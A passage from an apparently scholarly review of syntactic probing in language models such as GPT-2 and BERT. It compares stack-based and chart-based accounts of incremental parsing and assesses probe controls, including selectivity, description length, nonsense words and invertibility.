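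This affects later uses of the probe. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, trained MLP action probes on Pythia-70m, a small autoregressive model, and applied them to beginnings such as *After the politician signed the bill*. They describe GEN as "no relation" between the two words and count its probability towards the reading in which *the bill* is a subject. (Their label for the link from verb to object is LEFT-ARC. With the arrows as drawn above, it is RIGHT-ARC.)

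As a check, Hanna and Mueller replaced *signed* with verbs like *rejected*, which need an object. The probes mostly favored the link, as they should, but still gave GEN some probability. Hanna and Mueller took this as a sign that the probes are less sensitive than the model's own predictions to which readings the grammar permits. They may be right, but GEN should get some probability even after *rejected*, because the sentence can continue with *the bill that the senate had passed*. Their check can't distinguish a probe that wrongly keeps the subject reading open from one that rightly allows for a longer object.

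Comparing the surprisal of RIGHT-ARC after two verbs avoids much of the problem. If objects are equally likely to have a modifier after *left* and after *performed*, the factor (1 − m) is the same for both verbs, so subtracting one surprisal from the other cancels it. Eisape and colleagues base their comparison with GPT-2's behaviour on a difference of this kind, at the decision whether to link the verb to the noun. Subtraction doesn't cancel m for GEN, where m is part of a sum.

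Throughout *left the party that was raging*, the arc-standard stack is the same whether *party* will turn out to be an object or a subject. From *party* onwards, a model might have a definite expectation about which it will be, but the correct parse state can't represent that expectation until the relative clause ends. The probes can represent it only as a probability over later actions.

An arc-eager parser would record the link at once. The computational linguist Nivre treats arc-standard and arc-eager as variants of one stack-based family, both restricted to projective trees. The arc-eager parser compares the top of the stack with the newest word before putting that word on the stack. LEFT-ARC works much as before. RIGHT-ARC links the newest word to a head on the stack, then puts the word on the stack so that it can still collect dependents. SHIFT puts the word there without a link. A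 fourth action, REDUCE, removes a word that already has its head and needs no more dependents.

At *party*, this parser has to choose between RIGHT-ARC and SHIFT whether or not a relative clause follows. The probability of RIGHT-ARC would be p, and m would drop out. SHIFT still covers more than the Z analysis, since *party* may be a possessor, as in *the party's venue*, but this adds far fewer cases than including every object with a modifier would. The parse state would also differ between the two analyses throughout *that was raging*.

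Arc-eager parsing has its own disadvantage for garden-path sentences, because it commits to the object analysis earlier. Once *party* has *left* as its head, *went* cannot take it as a subject, and the parser can recover only if the beam has kept the other parse. Eisape and colleagues list arc-eager among the alternatives that might better suit the encoding of incremental structure, but they did not test it. It would fit the geometric probe better in at least one respect, because it could link two words at a short distance immediately. But the probe would need another signal to decide when to REDUCE, because the distance between a word and its head does not show whether the word's phrase is complete.

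## Parsing accuracy and the question of a stack

Eisape and colleagues scored their probes in two ways on the test sentences of the Penn Treebank. Action perplexity measures single decisions. It is the exponential of the average surprisal of the correct action, so lower is better. A probe that always gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, while one that gives the three actions equal probability has a perplexity of 3. UAS measures the whole trees that the beam search builds from the probe's own decisions.

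The no-stack probe had the best action perplexity, but the MLP probe had the best UAS. The geometric probe did worse than the MLP probe, which Eisape and colleagues expected because the MLP probe makes weaker assumptions. They plotted both scores layer by layer and based their argument on the ranking of the probes. Hanna and Mueller point out that accuracy is lower at the last layer. In their own MLP probes for Pythia-70m, the drop in UAS was larger, which they took to mean that the probe no longer recovered the direction of the links. A likely reason is that the last layer's states mainly serve to predict the next word and keep less information about earlier words.

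The two scores can disagree for reasons that have little to do with GPT-2. In *She said the dog bit the vet*, the MLP probe can't distinguish the two moments when *said* and *bit* are on top of the stack. It gives each action a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is one bit both times. But the search can still find the right tree. If the parser links *bit* to *said* too early, *vet* can no longer attach to *bit* and has to attach to *said*. If the probe gives the link from *said* to *vet* a probability of 0.05, and the correct link from *bit* to *vet* 0.9, the wrong parse scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the correct one scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

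The no-stack probe's perplexity is measured only on correct histories, but during parsing one wrong link stays in the probe's summary of past actions and can affect every later decision. The MLP probe uses only the top two words on the stack, which often form an ordinary pair even after a mistake.

### The argument for a stack

Eisape and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion about GPT-2 from the ranking. They assume that strong autoregressive models are good incremental parsers, citing earlier tests of the models' grammatical preferences. If so, the probe that parses best should be the one whose assumptions are closest to how the model parses. The MLP probe, which parsed best, uses a stack but no geometry, so they conclude that the best current account of parsing in these models "may be stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based".

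The assumption about incremental parsing has less support than it seems to. The dispute is about which procedure produces a model's grammatical preferences, and the preferences alone don't show this.

The MLP probe could outperform the geometric probe even if GPT-2 encoded trees purely as distances, because it receives both hidden states in full and can learn to approximate the distance between them. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against a geometric encoding either. The phrase "not necessarily" leaves this possibility open.

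The case for a stack therefore rests entirely on the comparison between the MLP probe and the no-stack probe, which comes only from the smallest GPT-2. A more basic problem is that the stack belongs to the decoding program. The program tracks which words are still open, selects the top two, passes their hidden states to the probe, which only classifies the pair, and then carries out the action. A 20-word sentence contains 190 pairs of words, but a correct run of the parser presents fewer than 40 of them to the probe. The program also guarantees that each word gets one head and that no links cross. Some of the accuracy must come from what the program does, and the scores do not show how much.

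The no-stack probe gets some of the same help, because during the search the program allows it only actions that are legal for the current stack and uses the stack to turn those actions into links. But the probe has to learn to keep track of the parse itself, and its lower UAS may mean that this is hard to learn from a treebank. A fairer test would give every probe an equally good record of the parse so far and vary the parsing procedure, for example by comparing arc-standard with arc-eager. If one procedure did much better than the others across models and layers, that would be some evidence about how the model itself represents the parse.

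GPT-2 itself has no operation that removes a word. The hidden states of attached words remain, and later words can still attend to them. To work like a stack, the model would need a way to mark which words are still open and to return to *bit* once the phrase *the vet* is complete. One could look for this by checking whether the newest word's hidden state, with no action history, identifies the word that should be next on the stack, but none of the three probes does this.

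Hanna and Mueller object in one line that the probe "assumes a specific mechanism unlikely to be encoded by the LM itself", but they don't argue for the claim there. The best reply is that the mechanism belongs to the parser around the probe, while the relation between two words that the probe measures could exist in a model with no stack. Their later results support this reply. They used the MLP probe without the parser and found that the features behind its output overlap far more than chance with those behind the model's predictions. But the reply gives up the claim that the model uses a stack, because if the pairwise relations are what matter, high accuracy is just as compatible with other ways of parsing.

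### Parsing with a chart

One alternative is a chart, a table of all the stretches of a sentence that could form a phrase. Chart parsers usually work with a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules such as "a clause consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". They use dynamic programming, a general method that solves small problems first, stores the answers, and combines them. If i, k and j are positions between words, the rule for filling the chart is:

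```
C(i, j, X) is true if the grammar has a rule X → Y Z
and, for some k between i and j, C(i, k, Y) and C(k, j, Z) are true
```

In other words, a stretch is a phrase of type X if it splits into two neighbouring phrases that X may consist of. For the sentence about the band, the chart includes these entries:

| Words | Phrase | Analysis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| *the party* | noun phrase | both |
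| *left the party* | verb phrase | NP |
| *the band left the party* | clause | NP |
| *left* | verb phrase | Z |
| *the band left* | clause | Z |
| *the party went on* | clause | Z |

A stack holds one analysis, so a stack parser needs several stacks to keep alternatives. A chart stores both analyses and uses the same entry for *the party* in each. When the parser reaches *went on*, it doesn't have to undo anything, because *the band left* is already in the chart. A probe trained on correct trees could succeed on a model that worked this way, since the chart contains the correct tree.

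To find out whether transformers do anything like this, researchers have trained them on artificial text with a known grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on strings from seven invented grammars. The hardest has only three words and six levels of phrases. It generates more than 10^80 strings, typically around 250 words long, so a network cannot memorise them. A short stretch usually has many possible analyses, and even someone who knows the rules needs dynamic programming to check a string. Allen-Zhu and Li considered a grammar of English derived from the Penn Treebank too easy for their purpose; a network with about 100,000 parameters can learn it.

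The networks learned to continue strings correctly most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes on the last layer to name the phrase that each word belongs to at every level below the whole string. For the hardest grammar, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Network | Smallest phrases | Next level | Next level | Next level | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
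| GPT-2 with a newer encoding of word position | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Network with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, a bidirectional model | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

These probes combine hidden states from the whole string, including later words, so their scores don't measure incremental parsing. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the hidden states of a phrase's last word and that word's immediate neighbours are enough to identify the phrase.

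This finding matters for the MLP probe, which reads the head of each partial tree. The head is the last word in *the dog* but the first in *bit the vet*, where a network like those of Allen-Zhu and Li would keep its information about the phrase around *vet*. If GPT-2 treats English the same way, the MLP probe is reading the wrong word for many phrases, and it might parse better if it used the last word of each partial tree instead.

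Allen-Zhu and Li also examined attention, subtracting the average for each distance because networks attend more to nearby words anyway. After this correction, words at the end of one phrase attended most strongly to the end of the neighbouring phrase. Dynamic programming needs this step because, to combine a phrase ending at k with one ending at j, the network has to fetch information from k while it processes j. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as strong evidence that the networks "largely mimic dynamic programming". They don't name a particular algorithm, because the same table can be filled in exponentially many ways.

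A stack parser would need the same step. The top two items on its stack are neighbouring phrases, and the lower one ends where the upper one begins, so combining them while processing j also means fetching information from k. Entries for possible phrases outside the correct tree, such as *left the party* when the sentence continues with *went on*, would be evidence for a chart in particular, but the probes tested only for phrases in the correct tree.

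In the network with fixed attention, each attention head averages a set number of preceding words, whatever they are, so it can't attend selectively to the end of a phrase. Yet probes recover trees from this network about as well as from any other in the table. For these grammars, then, a network can get a nearly perfect probe score without the attention pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li associate with dynamic programming.

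### What an ideal parser would score

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, used data closer to English. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a bidirectional model similar to BERT, on sentences generated from a probabilistic grammar learned from the Penn Treebank. These sentences follow English syntax but do not make sense, so neither the model nor the probe can use meaning to infer the syntax.

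They compared the models with the inside-outside algorithm, which fills a chart with probabilities. The inside probability of a stretch of words is the chance that a phrase of type X produces exactly those words:

```
inside(X, i, j) = Σ over rules X → Y Z and split points k of
                  P(X → Y Z) × inside(Y, i, k) × inside(Z, k, j)
```

The outside probability covers the rest of the sentence. Multiplying it by the inside probability gives the joint probability of the sentence and of the stretch being a phrase of that type. For a blanked-out word, the outside probabilities show how likely each part of speech is, which is what a model needs to fill the blank. Zhao and colleagues proved that on text from such a grammar, no method can fill blanks better than one based on this algorithm.

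The F1 score for bracketings combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds. On the generated sentences, a linear probe on the 12-layer model reached an F1 of 71.3% and a small neural probe 73.7%, while word vectors from before the first layer stayed below 41%. Probes trained on generated sentences and tested on real ones still reached 64.3% and 67.0%. The inside-outside algorithm, which has the full grammar, scored only 81.6% on the generated sentences because they are ambiguous and only one tree for each counts as correct.

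Judging a probe against a perfect score can be misleading, as the 81.6% figure shows. The models were closer to the best available parser than to perfection, and no probe could have recovered all of the missing accuracy. Nobody knows the equivalent ceiling for Eisape and colleagues' probes, but it must be lower for single actions than for finished sentences, because more structures are still possible at the beginning of a sentence.

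Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states to predict the algorithm's probability for each stretch of words, and tested them on treebank sentences. For two-word stretches in the 12-layer model, the correlation was 0.88 with a linear probe and 0.93 with a neural one. For ten-word stretches, the correlations fell to 0.51 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore carry information close to what the algorithm computes, especially for short phrases. The correlations don't show that the model, like the algorithm, builds long phrases out of short ones.

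It is also unclear how a model would fit the calculation into its layers. In the exact construction of Zhao and colleagues, each layer handles phrases of one length, so a 25-word sentence takes about 50 layers, each with 1,600 attention heads. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Using only the most frequent phrase types and compressing the probabilities reduced the heads per layer to 15 and lowered F1 by about 7 points, but the number of layers still grew with sentence length. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives constructions that do such parsing in parallel, in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of sentence length, so a shortage of layers does not rule out chart-like parsing.

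Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers only models that fill in blanks, and they leave autoregressive models to later work. For GPT-2, the corresponding task is to predict the next word from every analysis that is still possible. Suppose that at *party* the Z analysis has probability 0.3, and that *went* follows with probability 0.1 under Z and never under NP. An ideal model then gives *went* a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. It has to weigh both analyses to get this number, but it could do so with a chart, several stacks, or some other method.

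### Order over words and order over layers

Arc-standard processes a sentence word by word and builds its structure bottom-up, finishing each phrase before attaching it to its head. A transformer also computes in order, from layer to layer, and might build small phrases in its lower layers and clauses in its higher ones. Neither order implies the other. BERT receives the whole sentence at once, so it does not process the words in order, but it can still build structure bottom-up across its layers.

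*Derivational Probing* (2025) measures the order over layers. The study trained the distance probe on 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, which an automatic parser had analysed. It then scored two kinds of links separately, those inside a phrase such as the subject or object, and those between the main verb and its direct dependents, which make up the clause structure. For each kind it calculated an expected layer, the average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer adds to the UUAS:

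```
expected layer = Σ_l  l × (S(l) − S(l−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))
```

Here S(l) is the score with layers 0 to l available, and L is the last layer. With invented scores for a three-layer model:

| Links | S(0) | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside phrases | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 1.3 |
| Clause structure | 40 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 2.4 |

Both BERT-base and BERT-large showed the bottom-up pattern of this example. Clause structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types studied. Some of the difference may come from distance, because a main verb's links often span more words than links inside a phrase, and long links are harder for the probe in any model.

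The study also tested whether the layer at which clause structure emerges matters for behaviour. It used 1,000 sentences like *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes*, each paired with an ungrammatical version (here, with *avoids*). BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 cases and BERT-large in 983. Clause structure emerged earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures than in its successes. The study concludes that there is an optimal range of layers for building clause structure.

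This evidence is thin because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, the effects in the two models go in opposite directions, and the error bars reflect repeated training of the probe, not variation between sentences. The examples of failures are also odd. In *The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes*, for instance, both nouns are plural, so a model that took the wrong noun as the subject would still choose the right verb.

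An appendix repeats the layer analysis for GPT-2 small and medium. In these models, phrases and clause structure had nearly the same expected layer, which the study calls a parallel derivation. GPT-2 thus shows no bottom-up order across layers, at least in these short sentences. This removes one possible source of support for a stack, but it isn't evidence against one, because a stack would build structure word by word rather than layer by layer.

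Allen-Zhu and Li did find such an order in their autoregressive networks, where larger phrases became readable only in deeper layers. Their grammar has six levels of phrases and strings of hundreds of words, while *Derivational Probing* compares just two levels in single-clause sentences. GPT-2 may handle both levels in the same few layers, in which case the order would appear only in sentences with deeper embedding.

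## Control experiments on probe accuracy

The stack program accounts for some of the incremental probes' accuracy, and the probes' own training may account for more. A probe trains on thousands of annotated sentences. If it can identify the word from its hidden state, it can learn how individual words usually attach, for example that *the* attaches to a noun on its right and *of* usually attaches to something on its left. A probe with a million weights can memorize many such patterns, so it could parse tolerably well even if GPT-2 had computed nothing about the sentence's structure. Control experiments estimate how much of a probe's score could arise this way.

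### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on tasks that can be solved only by memorising an output for each word. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Suppose *the* attaches to the last word, *bit* to the first, and *dog* and *vet* to themselves. In *the dog bit the vet*, both articles then attach to *vet*, *bit* attaches to the first *the*, and each noun is its own head. These attachments don't follow from grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its rule. On words missing from the training set, it can do no better than guess.

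Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Task | Probe | Control task | Real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 71.2 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.8 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.2 | 97.3 | 4.2 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 82.4 | 89.0 | 6.6 |
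| Heads | MLP, one hidden layer | 93.0 | 92.3 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP, two hidden layers | 92.0 | 93.9 | 1.9 |

The bilinear probe scores each candidate head with a single matrix that compares two hidden states. It still learned 82% of the arbitrary attachments, so keeping a probe simple does not stop it from memorising. The MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the arbitrary heads than on the real ones.

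Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. The usual method was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did little to make the MLPs more selective. Shrinking the hidden layers or penalising large weights worked better. With two hidden layers of 50 units instead of 1,000, the MLP still found 92.8% of the heads, and its selectivity rose from 1.9 to 3.0. No MLP became as selective as the bilinear probe, but the MLPs found more heads. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the information about trees.

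A probe that can memorise arbitrary rules need not do so when a real regularity is available, so low selectivity does not show where the probe's accuracy comes from. High selectivity does not settle this either, because the control task detects only memorisation of individual words. A probe could learn from the treebank that any article attaches to the next noun. This rule would raise accuracy on the real task but not on the control task, even if the hidden states encoded only parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property being probed.

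Control tasks soon drew criticism. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memory, since knowing a language includes knowing its words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its method replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt to the language model. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the study suggested that it learned less on its own than ordinary probes.

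Selectivity depends on the probed model as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input.

### Baselines without training or context

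Another way to judge a probe's score is to compare it with the score from less informative inputs, as Hewitt and Manning did with context-free word vectors and an untrained network. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured distances between the raw hidden states, which shows what the trained map B adds.

These baselines rise with the power of the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the bilinear probe found 79.9% of heads from an untrained recurrent network and 89.7% from ELMo's first layer. The MLP with one hidden layer found 86.5% and 92.5%. The gap due to ELMo's training was therefore about ten points with the bilinear probe but six with the MLP. The MLP also did better on the untrained network than the bilinear probe did on ELMo's second layer (84.5%). A baseline from a linear probe therefore can't be used to judge the accuracy of an MLP.

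### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs, but not how complex it is or how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured performance and this effort together. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the correct labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct the labels. A good probe shortens the message because it predicts most labels in advance, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

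One method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. The other, the online code, charges for them indirectly. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels the total is:

```
L = t_1 × log2(K) − Σ_i log2 P_i(labels in block i+1 | hidden states)
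```

where P_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Take 1,000 parser actions of three kinds. The first 100 cost 158 bits. If a probe trained on them encodes the other 900 at 0.3 bits each, the total is 428 bits. If the regularity is harder to find and they cost 0.9 bits each, the total is 968 bits, even if both probes would be equally accurate after training on all 1,000.

On tags from ELMo's layer 0, which has no context, an MLP scored 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random labels. The online code was shorter for the real task, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the control task. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it cut two hidden layers of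 1,000 units to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

For syntax the advantage is smaller. Voita and Titov did not use the random-heads task, but they did test probes that name the type of link between two given words:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 80.9 | 175 |
| Untrained layers on top of layer 0 | 90.3 | 106 |
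| ELMo, layer 1 | 94.0 | 74 |

Training ELMo shortens the code by 30% compared with the untrained layers. It also cuts the error rate by 38%, from 9.7% to 6.0%, so in this case the error rate alone supports much the same conclusion. By both measures, more than half of the improvement over layer 0 comes from context that an untrained network already supplies.

### Nonsense words

A probe may also rely on meaning. In *the dog bit the vet*, knowledge of dogs and vets would help it find the subject even without grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed this help by replacing words in a test treebank with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The 1,361 invented words had regular English endings and matched the originals in part of speech and form. Function words such as *the* were kept, so the correct tree for each sentence did not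 change.

They trained two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using normal text, then tested them on normal sentences and on sentences with invented words. The first was Hewitt and Manning's distance probe. The second learns the same kind of map, but its training rewards correct spanning trees instead of correct distances. The second probe's UUAS was on average 15.4 points lower on the sentences with invented words. All three models still beat the baselines there, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of context-free word vectors combined with position.

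The distance probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances, did worse. One baseline ignores the words and uses the most frequent links for each sentence length, and BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for linking each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because a map B trained on normal text may fail on invented words even if the models represent the structure in a slightly different form. They had too few invented words to retrain the probes. GPT-2 may also be at a disadvantage. An invented word after *the* could be a noun or an adjective, and BERT can use the following words to decide which, but GPT-2 computes the word's hidden state without them.

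Later evidence suggests that the processing of structure does not depend on meaningful words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) located the neurons that causally affect models' grammaticality judgments, and found substantial overlap between those for English sentences and those for sentences of invented words. Probes that Zhao and colleagues trained on grammatical but senseless sentences kept much of their accuracy on real ones. But few probing studies run such a test. *Derivational Probing* names semantic cues as a limitation of its results and leaves testing with nonsense sentences to future work.

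Meaning is harder to separate from grammar in a garden-path sentence. Whether a verb can take an object is part of its grammar, so replacing *left* and *performed* with invented verbs would remove the contrast that the NP/Z comparison tests. Replacing only *party* with an invented noun would be more informative, because the noun might name something that can be performed, which a party can't be. If the difference between the two verbs then shrank, part of it had come from the implausible object rather than the verbs' grammar.

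### The information-theoretic argument

All these controls assume that we can separate what the hidden states contain from what the probe works out. Pimentel and colleagues argued that, as a matter of information, we can't. Let S be the sentence, R its hidden states, T a property of its parse, and I the mutual information between two of them:

1. To say that the hidden states encode the property is to say that they carry information about it, I(T; R).
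2. The model computes R from S alone. Processing can lose information about T but cannot add any, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
3. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a function exists that turns R back into S. Applying it is also processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The hidden states thus contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network if it also gives different sentences different hidden states. On this view, reading structure from the hidden states is no different from learning to parse, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train because it gives the best estimate of I(T; R). With a perfect probe, they would learn only about the language, not the model.

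To compare the model with something simpler, Pimentel and colleagues replace R with c(R), a version that keeps only the identity of each word, and define the gain:

```
gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)
```

For the type of link between two given English words, H(T) was 4.48 bits. Context-free fastText vectors left 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and a multilingual version of BERT left 0.45. Pimentel and colleagues describe the gain of 0.55 bits as 12% of the total, but it is also more than half of the uncertainty left by fastText. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true gain. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the estimate is off by the difference between the two probes' fitting errors, so it is reliable only if both probes fit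 about equally well.

For GPT-2, the argument applies to every sentence prefix. Suppose that after *Even though the band left the party*, 70% of continuations in the treebank make *party* the object. The prefix then leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the role of *party*, and so do GPT-2's hidden states. A perfect probe would give the object reading a probability of 70% because that is its frequency in the treebank, regardless of the probabilities GPT-2 assigns. So a well-calibrated probability from a probe is not by itself evidence of uncertainty in the model.

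### Whether language models are invertible

Step 3 assumes that different sentences have different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues argued informally that a coincidence is extremely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for autoregressive transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different texts, the distance between their final hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore give the two texts different final hidden states with probability one, and they showed that gradient descent preserves this through any finite number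 of training steps.

The theorem is stronger than step 3 requires, because the last token's hidden state alone identifies the whole text before it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of texts in each model they tested, including GPT-2, and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm recovers a text from the hidden states at all its positions. It tries tokens, using gradients to choose promising ones, until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test texts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per text.

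The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The representations of texts that were hard to tell apart also moved closer together as the texts got longer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions and identifies computing the inverse efficiently as the difficult part.

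Because GPT-2's hidden states are invertible, they preserve the information needed for a parse, as Pimentel and colleagues expected, so merely claiming that they contain one is uninformative. The later of the MLP action probe's two input vectors determines every word up to that point, so a powerful enough network could recover those words and parse them from scratch. But no larger network could tell apart the probe's two decisions about *said* and *bit* in *She said the dog bit the vet*, because neither vector contains information about the words that follow.

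### Ease of extraction and the choice of probe

The usual reply is that a scrambled text also contains its parse, but nobody would say that the text represents it. On this view, a parse should be easy to extract with limited computation, because the model's later layers have only limited computation to extract it with. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is worth studying and recommend that research turn to it, but in 2020 they knew of hardly any attempt to define it rigorously. Description length is one attempt. It replaces a sharp limit on the probe with a penalty for complexity, although the penalty still depends on the type of network and the training procedure agreed on in advance.

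The remaining problem is how to choose the family of probes. Probes from a very flexible family can learn to parse sentences themselves, while a restricted family may miss structure, as the bilinear probe seems to have missed some of ELMo's syntax. The right family would be able to extract the same information as the model's later layers, but nobody knows what those layers can extract.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that intervention experiments have the same problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, some researchers look for a map between its hidden states and the algorithm's variables, then swap a variable's value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. They also trained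 maps on Pythia models that had to complete sentences like *Kristi gave it to* with the recipient's name. A flexible map fitted the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, while linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in a trained model.

That result supports using linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they too can appear to find a feature that plays no part in the computation. A linear map can do this by combining a direction that the network uses with one that has no effect on the output.

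Sutter and colleagues write that the probing literature never resolved its debate about complexity and accuracy, and practice in 2026 supports this. Researchers still run control tasks, for example in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which probes for the type, length and depth of dependencies. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a modest consensus that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

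*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained distance probes on 13 models and based its argument on differences between constructions measured with the same probe, rather than on absolute scores. This comparison largely cancels out general skill that the probe acquired in training, but it does not remove a bias that favours one construction, so the method needs closely matched sentences.

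### Controls for the three incremental probes

Eisape and colleagues ran one of these controls, and only for the distance probe, by also applying it to GPT-2's word vectors from before the first layer. For the incremental probes, they report no control task, comparison with an untrained GPT-2, measure of description length or test with invented words. They list the question of what counts as a probe as a limitation of their study and rely on the combination of parsing, prediction and intervention to answer it. Comparing the three probes shows how well they do relative to each other, but not how well any of them would do without information from GPT-2.

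Each probe could learn something different on its own:

| Probe | What training alone could supply | Control that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | A typical depth for each word | Random depths for words; the same probe on context-free vectors |
| MLP | Which kinds of words link to each other | The same probe and parser on context-free vectors or parts of speech |
| No-stack | Which actions tend to follow each other | The same network without hidden states |

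The geometric probe has the least freedom, because its predictions depend only on one distance and two depths. But it may still be able to memorise, since a full-size matrix B for the smallest GPT-2 has almost 590,000 entries, and Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe memorised well with a single matrix.

The MLP probe is more open to this criticism because its three layers of 768 units and dropout of 0.2 are close to the designs that Hewitt and Liang found unselective. Their figures don't carry over directly, since they come from ELMo and from a probe that chooses among all the words of a sentence. The MLP probe has an easier task, because it chooses one of three actions for a given pair of words, and the words' parts of speech often determine the answer. Its UAS needs a baseline from an untrained GPT-2 with the same MLP and beam search, which would show how much UAS part-of-speech knowledge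 and the parser's rules produce together.

Context-free vectors would also test the NP/Z comparison. Given only the words *left* and *party*, or *performed* and *party*, the MLP probe could still learn from the treebank that *left* takes objects more readily than *performed*. The probe's output would then differ between the verbs even without GPT-2's processing of the sentence.

Another concern is that the no-stack probe's recurrent network takes past actions as input, and for the perplexity scores these came from the correct trees, not from GPT-2. In a full run, half of the actions are GEN. If the rest are split equally between the two kinds of link, a predictor based only on these frequencies has a perplexity of about 2.8. A predictor that also uses past actions can do much better, because they determine what is on the stack. The no-stack probe's perplexity, the best of the three, may therefore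 be due in good part to the grammar of action sequences. A control task that assigns random labels to words would not detect this.

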